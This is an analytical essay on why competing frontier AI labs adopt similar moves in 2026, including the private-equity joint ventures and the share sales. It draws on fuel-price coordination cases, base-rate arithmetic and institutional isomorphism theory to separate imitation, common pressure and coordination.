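# What parallel moves by competing AI companies reveal about their incentives

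## What similar moves can and cannot show

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the Google division that makes Gemini; and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. These companies compete, but they often adopt similar products, deals, structures or policies within a short period, a pattern called strategic convergence. For instance, rival labs announced similar joint ventures in May 2026 and made similar calls to slow AI development in September.

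Similar moves by competing AI companies do not by themselves show why the companies made them. Some observers suspect a secret deal. Others conclude that commercial pressure left the companies no choice, and go on to predict how they will treat safety. Either explanation may be right in a given case.

### How the labs earn money and what they compete for

Labs mostly sell access to their models. Businesses pay by usage, and individuals pay for subscriptions. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and about 80 percent of it came from usage fees paid by businesses, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. OpenAI first grew through consumer subscriptions but has also shifted toward business customers. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and more than half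 came from businesses, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. OpenAI also sells advertising.

The largest expense is computing power. In the same half-year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve its paying customers. It has also promised cloud companies at least $475 billion in future purchases. It must pay much of that no matter how little its customers use Claude, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn notes that two of the suppliers are SpaceXAI and Google's parent, Alphabet. Both have models that compete with Anthropic's, so rivals in this industry have ordinary business reasons to be in touch.

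AI companies compete for customers with new models and lower prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts and to agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user. The companies also compete for capital. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public raised $81 billion in November 2026 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Google had announced plans in the spring to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The companies are also competing for what this capital buys. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the race to the stock market as a race for chips, data centers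 and talent.

### Why outsiders have to infer incentives

An incentive is anything in a company's situation that makes one course of action more rewarding than another for the people who decide, whether the reward is money, control or standing. Incentives differ from motives, so a chief executive may care a great deal about safety and still have a strong incentive to release a model early.

Outsiders seldom see incentives directly, and at a private company they may not even see the accounts. OpenAI's revenue is an example. At the end of September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at nearly $70 billion. In December, Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relayed a figure of $50 billion for the end of November and added that it had hardly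 moved in two months. The two accounts therefore differ by almost $20 billion for about the same date. Blake attributes part of the gap to accounting treatment. A quarter of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, which is closer to the lower figure, but an outsider cannot check either one.

A company's public filings offer some evidence of its incentives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must file before selling shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty leaves open how much weight each gets when they conflict. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds other parts of the filing more revealing. He takes them to mean that Anthropic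 will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI research. That comes close to a declared incentive. But the company was writing for investors, and Mowshowitz thinks it played down the costs it would bear for safety, so the filing needs checking against what the company does, just as a press release would.

### Three separate questions

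People who discuss convergence tend to treat three questions as one: why the companies converged, which of the pressures on them will persist, and what they will do about safety. The rush to the stock market in 2026 shows how much the answers can differ.

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all took steps that year toward raising money from public investors. The cost of computing power is an obvious possible reason, although one company's preparations may also have hurried the others. Whether the pressure will last depends on the companies' finances. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the share sale at $131 billion. Even with the $81 billion from the sale, that covers less than half of its minimum cloud commitments, so Anthropic will have to keep growing to pay for the rest. OpenAI's need for capital is, if anything, more urgent. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter and,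 as Landymore recounts, has had trouble closing a $20 billion funding round.

Similar moves do not settle how the need for revenue affects safety-relevant behavior. That term covers actions, rather than statements, that change the risk from a company's models, such as testing, delaying or restricting a release. A lab that must grow fast has a reason to release its next model early. But the same need for revenue can also give it a reason for caution, because business customers who can leave at short notice may leave over a serious accident as readily as over a late product. Which effect is stronger will vary with the company and the kind of risk, and only the record of tests, delays and restrictions can show it.

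### Five explanations for the same price rise

In *Price fixing*, a guidance page, the US Federal Trade Commission answers a reader who saw every petrol station in town raise its price by the same amount on the same day and wants to know whether this is illegal. The agency replies that it might be, but that the stations might also be responding independently to the same market conditions. These two possibilities can be divided further into five.

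Common pressure is an outside condition that pushes several companies toward the same choice without any of them copying another. For example, when crude oil becomes more expensive, every filling station pays more for fuel and passes the cost on. A paper before the German parliament, the Bundestag, described such a shock in 2026, when fighting in the Middle East drove up oil prices worldwide.

Imitation means one company copies another because it trusts the other's judgment or fears being left behind. For example, the owner of a small fuel station sees the big chain across the road raise its price, assumes the chain knows more about costs, and does the same.

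Companies can become alike by following a pattern that someone else sets. A government or powerful investor may demand the same thing of all of them, or managers with the same training may consider the same practice proper. For example, since 1 April 2026 German law has allowed petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, so any increases happen at the same time.

Tacit coordination occurs when rivals, without any agreement, stick to a course that is profitable for all of them because each expects the others to respond to what it does. For example, a gas station raises its price and keeps it there because it expects nearby stations to follow and knows they would lower their prices if it lowered its own. A company can imitate a rival without predicting what others will do next.

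In an explicit agreement, companies communicate and commit to a common course. Park reported in *Gasoline price-fixing charged in Quebec* that gas station operators in several Quebec towns phoned each other in advance to agree on the new price and when to change it. Prosecutors charged 39 people and 15 companies, according to *Irving pleads guilty in Quebec gasoline cartel case* (2017), a statement from Canada's Competition Bureau.

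A driver passing the pumps sees the same thing in all five cases, and even far better data may not settle the matter. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 15 years of daily prices from every station in the Australian city of Perth, about 1.6 million observations. From 2010, the large chains raised prices on Thursdays and then cut them by exactly two cents a liter each day until the next Thursday. The average retail margin, which is the pump price less the wholesale price, rose from 4.85 to 10.01 cents a liter. Part of that increase was national, but Perth's margins grew by 1 to 3.5 cents more than those of other Australian cities, depending on the method. BP, the largest retailer, had been raising prices at some of its stations each Wednesday, so the others could see what to charge on Thursday. Byrne and de Roos interpret this as tacit coordination through prices, but they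 write that they cannot rule out phone calls. Investigators in Quebec had evidence of coordination by phone because they had intercepted about 200,000 calls.

A price rise without a rise in costs also doesn't prove that rivals have talked to each other. *Nonzero-sum stochastic impulse games* (title shortened), a mathematical study of energy retailing, illustrates this with a simulation.

The two retailers in that 2021 study could not communicate, and the wholesale price had no upward trend, yet on average over ten thousand runs both retailers' prices rose and stayed close together.

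The explanations can also apply at the same time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht, Gregor and colleagues, 2026) examined some 15,000 German stations in the weeks around the introduction of the noon rule. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a liter, most strongly at the start, while diesel margins did not change significantly. The law set the time of the increase but not its size. The economists say predictable timing could make tacit coordination easier, though they did not establish that it had. A single increase at noon might therefore result from a combination of expensive crude, the law and each station's confidence about what its neighbors would do.

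### Why the cause matters

How long the similarity lasts depends on which of the five causes produced it. A common pressure persists until conditions change, whatever any one company decides. A rule compels companies to act alike only as long as it is enforced. An agreement lasts only while the companies keep it, and each can usually gain by quietly breaking it.

Imitators can reverse when the leader does, but they can also learn to carry on without it, as petrol retailers did in Perth. In one week of 2010, BP skipped its usual Wednesday price increase. Coles and Woolworths, two supermarket chains that sell petrol, did not raise their prices on Thursday and waited until Friday, after BP and another large retailer, Caltex, had moved. When BP repeated the experiment later, both chains raised prices on Thursday anyway. BP stopped leading in August 2012, and the Thursday increases continued until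 the data ended in early 2015. An analyst who had studied only the first experiment would have wrongly expected the chains to keep waiting for a leader.

Tacit coordination depends on expectations, and one company can upset them. In August 2009 Caltex moved its petrol price increases to Fridays and the other chains followed, but BP kept to Wednesdays for four months before it gave in. During that time, BP's prices were 10 to 15 percent above its rivals' for two days each week. The weekly cycle then broke down until the following February. Coordination can recover after such a breakdown, as the far higher margins of later years show. *Negotiating Coordination*, a newer study of petrol retailing, finds that recurring price wars helped firms settle on a pricing pattern.

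The same differences would matter if several frontier labs began to hold back new models for extra testing. If a law required the delay, the delay would last as long as the law did. If the labs were following one respected company, the delay might end as soon as that company resumed its releases. If the same accident had frightened all of them, their caution might fade as the memory did, without any lab breaking a promise.

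### The order of work

An analyst can take the problem in five steps.

1. Establish the convergence. Compare what each company did, and when, before explaining anything. Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, for example, but OpenAI put off its listing until 2027.
2. List the possible causes. Write down all five, including the dull ones, because a story about rivalry or collusion is more memorable than one about the price of chips.
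3. Separate them. Look for evidence that one explanation makes much more likely than another does, such as the order of the decisions, records of contact between the companies, or the conduct of a company that the supposed pressure did not reach.
4. Infer the incentive. Ask what the best-supported cause will reward from now on, and ask it of each company in turn. Google can pay for AI out of an established business, so a shortage of outside capital would press on it less than on OpenAI.
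5. Check the inference against safety-relevant behavior. If the incentive favors speed, testing periods should shrink or restrictions loosen when competition sharpens. If they do not, either the analyst has misread the incentive or something else, such as a law or the convictions of the people in charge, outweighs it.

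## Checking that the companies really converged

On 4 May 2026, news broke that Anthropic and OpenAI had each formed a company with private equity firms to install AI in businesses. Private equity firms use investors' money to buy whole companies and aim to sell them later at a profit, so a lab that partners with one gains a route into all the businesses that firm owns. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and OpenAI establish joint ventures on Wall Street* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller said the two labs seemed to be in "parade-style lockstep". A researcher can check that impression by building a dated record of what each company did and estimating how often the same coincidence would happen by chance.

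### Rules for the record

Before looking up any dates, the analyst should decide what counts as the move, which companies to compare and over what period. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the definitions until the companies appear to have converged.

Whether Google made the same move, for example, depends on how the move is defined. Two weeks after the other labs' news, Google and the private equity firm Blackstone announced a joint venture with $5 billion of Blackstone's money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Blackstone launch AI infrastructure joint venture* (2026). That venture rents out computing power, but it would count under a loose definition such as "a joint venture with private equity". *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) grouped the three companies because all of them were turning to engineers who work inside customers'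 businesses. Under a narrower definition, "a new company, part-owned by private equity firms, that installs the lab's models", Google did not make the move. It was negotiating licenses that would open its Gemini models to the companies owned by Blackstone and two other firms, KKR and EQT, and planned to leave installation to consultants, according to The Next Web's *Google is not building a consultancy. It is writing a licensing agreement*.

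The analyst should choose which companies to list by something other than whether they made the move, such as the capability of their models. Leaving out companies that did nothing makes it look as if no company could resist the pressure to act. A list based on capability would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google's entry would show the license talks. If a search for a similar venture at xAI found nothing, the analyst should record that in xAI's entry, along with where they looked.

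For each company, the record needs both the date work began and the date the public heard of it, because a large deal takes months. It should also name the source of each date, since press accounts contain minor errors. For example, The Next Web's article on Google dates both ventures to Sunday, 3 May, but Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) is dated Monday, 4 May.

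An analyst who takes up the subject because of a striking day has already seen the dates, and so can't choose the rules for what counts as a match in that case without knowing the outcome. The analyst can still write the rules down and apply them to new cases, for instance by listing every company the four labs form over the following year and counting how many match.

### The two ventures of May 2026

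Anthropic's talks are the earliest known step. They began several months before March 2026, according to Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI*. The news site The Information reported them on 11 March, and Balakrishnan (2026) summarized that report a day later in *Anthropic in talks to form consulting venture*. A dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude disrupted the talks for a time, as Reuters' *Anthropic in talks with private equity firms on AI joint venture* relayed.

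OpenAI's plans surfaced five days after Anthropic's. On 16 March, Reuters' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) described advanced talks with four other firms: TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo confirmed in the same article that the company was building a "deployment arm". Nobody has reported when OpenAI's talks started.

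The plans kept changing. In April, Anthropic intended to invest about $200 million and had no public timetable, according to The Next Web (2026). It later committed $300 million, and the investors it named in May did not include Permira, a private equity firm that took part in the spring talks. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* reported in advance that OpenAI's deal was expected to close in early May.

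At 9:38 a.m. New York time on 4 May, MT Newswires' *OpenAI Forms $10 Billion AI Deployment Venture With Private Equity Backing* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story based on one unnamed source. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which covers Anthropic's formal announcement, is timestamped 10:37. So Anthropic announced its venture that day, while news of OpenAI's came from a leak. OpenAI (2026) published its own announcement on 11 May.

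Both ventures send engineers to work beside a customer's employees and build AI systems around those employees' jobs, a method the data company Palantir made popular. Anthropic's announcement lists community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as typical customers. OpenAI's announcement cites more than 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor. The financial terms described in Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) differ much more.

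| | Anthropic's venture | OpenAI's venture |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $1.5 billion | More than $4 billion |
| Valuation | About $1.5 billion | $10 billion before the new money |
| The lab's own share of the money | $300 million | $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion |
| Control | Anthropic has a minority stake, level with the lead investors | OpenAI has a majority stake and shares with extra votes |
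| Lead investors | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman | TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield |
| Terms for investors | Common shares without special protection, under the March plan | OpenAI guarantees a 17.5 percent return, and gains have a cap |

Headlines that compare a $10 billion venture with a $1.5 billion one exaggerate the gap, because the $10 billion is a valuation and the investors put in far less. The size of OpenAI's guarantee is also uncertain. Axios describes a 17.5 percent gain for investors who leave after five years, while The Next Web describes 17.5 percent a year. On $4 billion, the first would be $0.7 billion in total, and the second would be about $5 billion over five years if it compounds. Both versions should be reported until a contract or filing settles the matter.

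After the launch, both ventures bought small consulting firms to get engineers quickly. OpenAI's venture began with Tomoro, which had about 150 engineers, and in July agreed to buy Northslope, which would add hundreds more (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). At the end of July, OpenAI's venture was still choosing its first customers, according to a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article (赵, *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*).

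Anthropic's venture bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm, in May to be its core, according to Business Wire's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic*. The venture took the name Ode with Anthropic on 15 July, and Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced that two of Fractional's founders would run it. Ode uses Claude where it can and rivals' models where it cannot, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. It bought another consultancy in August, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*. Anthropic also plans a similar company for Europe with the London firm Hg, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*. In November, the labs and their backers were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers, according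 to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

### How often chance would do the same

Suppose two companies each make major announcements on 24 of the 250 working days in a year, with the days chosen independently and at random. The chance that both announce something on a given day is 24/250 × 24/250, so over 250 days they would share 24 × 24 / 250, or about 2.3, days on average. The chance of at least one shared day in the year is about 92 percent. Four labs make six pairs, which raises the expected number of shared days to about 14 a year, counting each pair separately.

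The figure of 24 is an assumption that an analyst can replace with a count. On Anthropic's *Partnerships* page, for instance, the three newest posts date from 18 September, 8 October and 27 October 2026, a pace of about 18 a year for partnerships alone.

This is why choosing striking cases afterwards is misleading. Someone who picks five or six of the 14 coincidences, and ignores the days when only one lab made news, can compile an impressive list of parallel moves by companies that paid each other no attention.

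A joint venture with private equity is much rarer than a product launch. If two companies each make one such move on a random day within the same 60 working days, roughly the time from the first press reports in March to early June, the chance that both moves fall on the same day is 1 in 60. The shared date of 4 May therefore looks like more than luck.

But the calculation compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's leak, and OpenAI's own announcement came five working days after Anthropic's. Of the 3,600 possible pairs of dates in a 60-day window, 630 are five working days apart or less, so two announcements would fall that close by chance about one time in six. An analyst who would have found "the same week" just as remarkable as "the same day" must use the one-in-six figure. Both calculations also assume that each lab would form such a venture that spring, which needs explaining more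 than the date does.

The arithmetic also assumes independence, meaning that one company's date doesn't help predict the other's. In practice, companies avoid holidays and save up news for events. OpenAI made more than 20 major announcements on 29 September alone, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If two labs each picked their 24 days from the same 125 popular ones, the expected number of shared days would double to 4.6, even with no contact between them.

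A press office that hears of a competitor's launch may also rush out its own news to share the attention, which makes shared dates more common than they would be by chance. Or it may hold the news for another day to avoid competing for attention, which makes shared dates less common.

Leaks also link the dates, because the same reporters cover both companies and a story about one prompts them to look for news of the other. News could have spread before 4 May. AdvancedAI, a minor website, states that the Wall Street Journal had described Anthropic's deal the day before. Goldman Sachs, which invested in Anthropic's venture, also appears on OpenAI's list of partners, although Axios understood that each venture barred its shareholders from investing in the other. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's news prompted the OpenAI leak, but it could have, and the 1 in 60 figure holds only if it did not.

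### Date, decision period and design

Companies can share an announcement date, a decision period, or a design. The date is the weakest evidence about incentives. If Bloomberg's source had kept quiet, the two ventures might have become public a week apart, but the companies would have had the same reasons for forming them.

The period when the labs were deciding is more informative. Both were negotiating by the middle of March, so nothing that happened later can explain why they started. Both were considering going public, and both had customers who struggled to get value from the models they paid for, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* describes. The overlap does not show whether one lab followed the other, because the record does not show when OpenAI's talks began.

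Design is the best evidence of the companies' incentives, because it shows what each gave up to get what it wanted. Both labs took on the slow and costly work of installing AI and let outside investors share the proceeds in return for money and customers. Google's license talks show that a lab could approach the same kind of investor without doing either. Some of the resemblance deserves less weight because the labs had earlier examples to draw on. Palantir's method was well known, and Axios points out that Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture set up a similar company, Avanade, in 2000.

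The differences in design matter as much as the similarities. OpenAI kept control and guaranteed its investors a return, which it will owe them even if the business disappoints. This suggests that it wanted control and outside money badly enough to carry much of the risk itself. Anthropic accepted a minority stake and, under the terms reported in March, offered no such guarantee. DIGITIMES's *OpenAI, Anthropic race to lock in enterprise AI deals* called the two models "nearly identical", which is a fair description of how they reach customers but not of how they divide the risk.

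## Considering imitation, compulsion and professional norms

Anthropic and OpenAI may each have formed a venture with private equity firms because they judged it the best way to sell AI. But sociologists have long argued that organizations also become similar for reasons that have little to do with what works best: they depend on the same powerful institutions, copy one another, and hire people who learned the same way of doing things.

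### The 1983 argument

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave this idea its best-known form in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), which examines what makes organizations so similar. Each had already studied a field that was losing its variety. DiMaggio had worked on cultural organizations in nineteenth-century New England, and Powell on American book publishing, where large corporations were buying up family firms. The "iron cage" is an image from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that market competition and the modern state were spreading bureaucracy into every part of life. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the market as the main forces spreading bureaucracy.

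DiMaggio and Powell defined an organizational field as all the organizations that make up a recognized area of activity, including suppliers, customers and regulators as well as competitors. In AI, the field would include chipmakers, cloud companies and government testing bodies along with the labs. They argued that once a field has taken shape, its members watch one another and deal with the same outsiders. Managers keep trying to improve their own organizations, but they draw on the same few organizational models, so their changes make the organizations more alike. DiMaggio and Powell called this process institutional isomorphism and described three mechanisms that produce it.

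Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by organizations that others depend on and from society's expectations. A legislature can penalize companies that lack a certain procedure, and a funder can give money only to applicants that have one. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that the more an organization depended on another, the more it would come to resemble it. They also expected more uniformity in fields where a single source supplies most of the resources.

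Mimetic isomorphism is copying in response to uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell which methods lead to success, or who disagree about what counts as success, tend to copy organizations that seem to be doing well. They may copy deliberately, for instance by hiring consultants to compare them with competitors, or unintentionally, as employees bring habits from their last job. If this is right, organizations will copy more when they understand their technology poorly or have ambiguous goals.

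Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who took the same degrees and attend the same conferences come to share a view of how to do their job properly, and they bring it to the organizations that hire them. DiMaggio and Powell therefore expected the most similarity among organizations that recruit on academic credentials and whose managers are active in professional associations.

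Imitation, compulsion and professional norms can act on one organization at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts what the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell saw at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut its funding. Because it relied on government money, the station had reason to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It also brought in consultants, who advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees across America, because they spread a few models wherever they go.

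### When one form simply works best

An older explanation doesn't depend on imitation, compulsion or professional norms. Under this explanation, which Boxenbaum summarizes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, organizations in the same environment take on similar forms because each is looking for the most efficient fit with it. For example, airlines fly similar jets because a very different design would burn more fuel, whatever other airlines or regulators thought of it.

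The two accounts lead to different predictions about who will adopt a practice and what they will gain. If a practice spreads because it improves efficiency, only organizations that would benefit should adopt it, and adopters should perform better. If it spreads through institutional pressure, even organizations that have no use for it will adopt it, because it brings them legitimacy, meaning that others see them as properly run. Some will adopt it in name only, which sociologists call decoupling.

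DiMaggio and Powell intended their theory to replace the older one only in some cases. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture given forty years later, summarizes their article in 75 words. According to that summary, organizations in the same niche will become similar anyway when competition is fierce and weeds out poor performers. The three mechanisms apply when competition does not work this way and the field is well structured.

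This condition matters for frontier labs. A lab that sells a worse product at a higher price soon loses business customers, so competition alone could account for similar products and sales methods. A safety policy, by contrast, aims to prevent accidents that are rare and may never have happened, so a lab can go years without learning whether its policy works. DiMaggio and Powell's theory should therefore explain more about the labs' safety policies than about their commercial ventures.

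### Early and late adopters

Comparing early and late adopters of a practice is one way to tell whether they adopted it to meet a need or to conform. If the practice solves a problem, organizations with that problem should adopt it first. Once it is seen as a sign of a well-run organization, others will adopt it whether or not they have the problem.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker applied this test in 1983 to civil service reform in American cities. The reform replaced patronage, in which politicians gave city jobs to their supporters, with hiring on merit and protection from dismissal for political reasons. *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine, 2024) reports that Tolbert and Zucker's sample was 252 cities with more than 30,000 residents. Cities adopted the reform quickly where state law required it, as it did early on in New York, Massachusetts and Ohio. Elsewhere it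 spread slowly, and the first to adopt it tended to be larger cities and those with a larger middle class, which Tolbert and Zucker measured by smaller shares of manufacturing workers and illiterate residents. Later, these characteristics no longer predicted which cities would reform. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the later cities were conforming to an accepted idea of how to run a city.

The weakness of this design is that it infers conformity from the disappearance of a correlation, which any unmeasured cause could also explain. Anzia and Trounstine found one possible cause in data on more than 1,000 municipal governments. City employees stood to gain job security from the reform, and cities where firefighters had organized early were significantly more likely to adopt it in the first decades of the twentieth century. In 1932, firefighters in Salem, Oregon, dropped leaflets across the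 city in support of a civil service ordinance. Anzia and Trounstine accept that their data make it hard to isolate a cause, and they do not claim that employees were behind every reform. But some cities that seemed to be conforming may have been responding to pressure from their own firefighters.

James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell improved on the test in 1997 by looking at what organizations adopted as well as when. They combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals that could adopt total quality management, a set of methods for finding and correcting faults in routine work. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Late adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy rather than efficiency. If the standard version had been the best one, they should have become more efficient too. Researchers can also measure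 conformity directly with this design, by comparing each hospital's program with the standard one.

Other organizations have done the opposite of what the theory predicts. In a study published in 1996, Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac followed 631 private liberal arts colleges. When students began to want vocational programs, many of the colleges added them, against the norms of liberal education. The colleges became less alike over time and generally did not copy the most prestigious among them, and those that broke with tradition did not suffer for it. In a blog post, *In Which I Rise to the Bait*, Postrel (2007) argues that this result is especially damaging to the theory because DiMaggio and Powell had used universities as their model of a field that constrains its members. He writes that the theory should have worked there if it was going to work in a straightforward way anywhere.

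### Telling copying from learning

In *Follow the Leader*, Heather Haveman (1993) studied imitation among savings and loan associations, American lenders that specialize in home mortgages, as they moved into new financial markets. She argued that the number of firms in a market has an inverted-U relationship with the rate at which others enter. Entry speeds up as the first arrivals make the market seem normal for such firms to enter, then slows as later arrivals crowd it. She found that the associations tended to follow successful firms in particular, as the theory of mimetic isomorphism predicts.

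But the same pattern could arise without imitation. *Competition or Imitation?* (Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, 2021) uses Haveman's study as an example of how researchers have for decades observed similar behavior occurring together and interpreted it as imitation. Several lenders might enter a market in close succession because demand there has grown, and the most successful might arrive first because they have the money and staff. A lender might also follow a rival strategically, to avoid losing customers to it, rather than in response to uncertainty.

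Even real copying can be a sensible way to learn. Suppose a lab's managers think a new kind of venture is as likely to succeed as to fail. Their analysts, who are right two times out of three, advise against it, which makes the odds 2 to 1 against. Then two rivals go ahead, each on the advice of its own equally reliable analysts. If what works for them would also work for this lab, each rival's decision doubles the odds of success, to even after the first and 2 to 1 in favor after the second. The managers should then overrule their own analysts and copy.

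But if the second rival merely copied the first, its decision adds no information and the odds stay even. So when several companies make the same move, it may reflect the judgment of only one or two of them. An outsider who counts five adopters as five separate endorsements will be too confident that the move is good.

Learning and conformity look the same when a company adopts a practice, but they should differ afterward. If the results are bad, a company that copied the practice to learn has a reason to drop it, while one that copied it to look respectable has a reason to keep it for as long as its investors, customers or regulators approve.

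### How strong the pressures are

Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander pooled the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009). They concluded that social structure has only a weak influence on what organizations do. They also found that organizations that adopt accepted practices improve both their reputations and their substantive performance.

*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (2007), a working paper from an earlier stage of the project, reports averages from 51 studies. The average correlation with similarity among organizations was 0.07 for coercive pressure, 0.09 for mimetic pressure and 0.10 for normative pressure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are small. If half of all organizations face strong pressure to adopt a practice and half of all organizations adopt it, a correlation of 0.10 means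 that 55 percent of those under pressure adopt it, compared with 45 percent of the rest. The final article's figures may differ, since the two versions differ on at least one other finding: the working paper found only mixed support for substantive benefits.

The effects also varied widely around the averages. For coercive and normative pressure, the range that covers 80 percent of the estimated true effects included zero, so in some settings the pressure may do nothing or have the opposite effect. Mimetic effects were small but more consistently positive. They came mostly from organizations copying what many others had done, and less from copying the biggest or most successful. If frontier labs behave the same way, a lab would be more likely to adopt a practice because most of its rivals have it than because the market leader does.

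The labs may show even less isomorphism than these averages suggest. Heugens and Lander found weaker effects in private organizations than in public ones, and in the United States than elsewhere. Studies that followed organizations over time also found weaker effects than studies that measured them only once. Heugens and Lander suggest this may be because organizations grow more alike in some periods and less alike in others. Another possible reason is that a single measurement cannot show whether the pressure came before the similarity.

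Published studies may also overstate support for the theory. More recent studies reported larger effects, and Heugens and Lander suspect that contrary findings became harder to publish as the theory gained acceptance. When they checked for this bias, they found that only slightly more tests supported the theory in published studies (60 percent) than in unpublished ones (55 percent). But only four of the 51 studies were unpublished, so the check could easily have missed a real bias.

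Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein pointed out in 1999 that researchers who cited DiMaggio and Powell concentrated on imitation (mimetic isomorphism) and neglected coercion and professional norms, even where pressure from a powerful organization or a profession could have produced the same behavior. The working paper's data have the same imbalance. Of its 184 estimates linking a pressure to similarity, 89 concern imitation, 56 coercion and 39 professional norms. Researchers often measure only whether organizations became alike and assume the mechanism. A journalist who writes that one AI lab "copied" another merely because it acted second makes the same mistake.

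### What the theory's author would change

In his 2023 lecture, Powell raised objections that he and DiMaggio would make if a journal sent them their own article to review. He noted that coercive isomorphism sounds a lot like resource dependence, an older theory in which organizations adapt to whoever controls the things they need. The article has no account of how practices die out, although a new one often has to displace an old one. It also doesn't explain what happens when the mechanisms conflict, for instance when two professions in the same organization disagree. Powell also said the article had left out the mechanisms of proselytizing, in which someone champions and broadcasts a practice, and convening, in which someone brings organizations together and sets the agenda.

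He said the article succeeded anyway because it was short and had a catchy title, and he thought nobody would have read it if it had dealt with all the complications. Beckert (2010) argues that its popularity left later researchers with a one-sided picture in which organizations only ever converge. The same mechanisms can also drive organizations apart. For example, two governments can compel companies to act in different ways, and companies that copy different leaders will come to differ.

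### Signs to look for at frontier labs

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 measures these mechanisms at frontier labs. Scholars who have connected isomorphism with AI have mostly studied the organizations that use it. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI tools learn from the pooled data of many customers and then make the choice that suits the average one. Companies that let the same tool make decisions about hiring or scheduling may therefore grow alike without meaning to copy one another. The argument could extend to labs that use AI to run their own operations, but they make it mainly by reasoning, with an example from scheduling software, and do not test it on AI developers. An analyst trying to identify the mechanism at work in a lab therefore has to collect the evidence directly.

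An inquiry into compulsion should start with whoever the labs depend on, such as a shared investor. Anthropic and Google both made deals with Blackstone. If Blackstone had pressed them to adopt the same arrangement, the two deals should look alike. They don't, so pressure from Blackstone does not explain why Anthropic chose the form it did. An investor or supplier could still impose smaller things, such as a security standard. In that case, the same requirement would appear in several labs' contracts, and only those labs would then make the same change.

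Governments can compel labs to test their models. The sign of compulsion is a change that follows an official demand and appears only at the labs the demand covers. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a partial comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. If the signatories' testing became similar while Meta's stayed different, the code would be a plausible cause. If Meta's testing changed in the same way, the code could not be the whole explanation, but the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, could still be a cause because it applies to Meta whether or not it signs.

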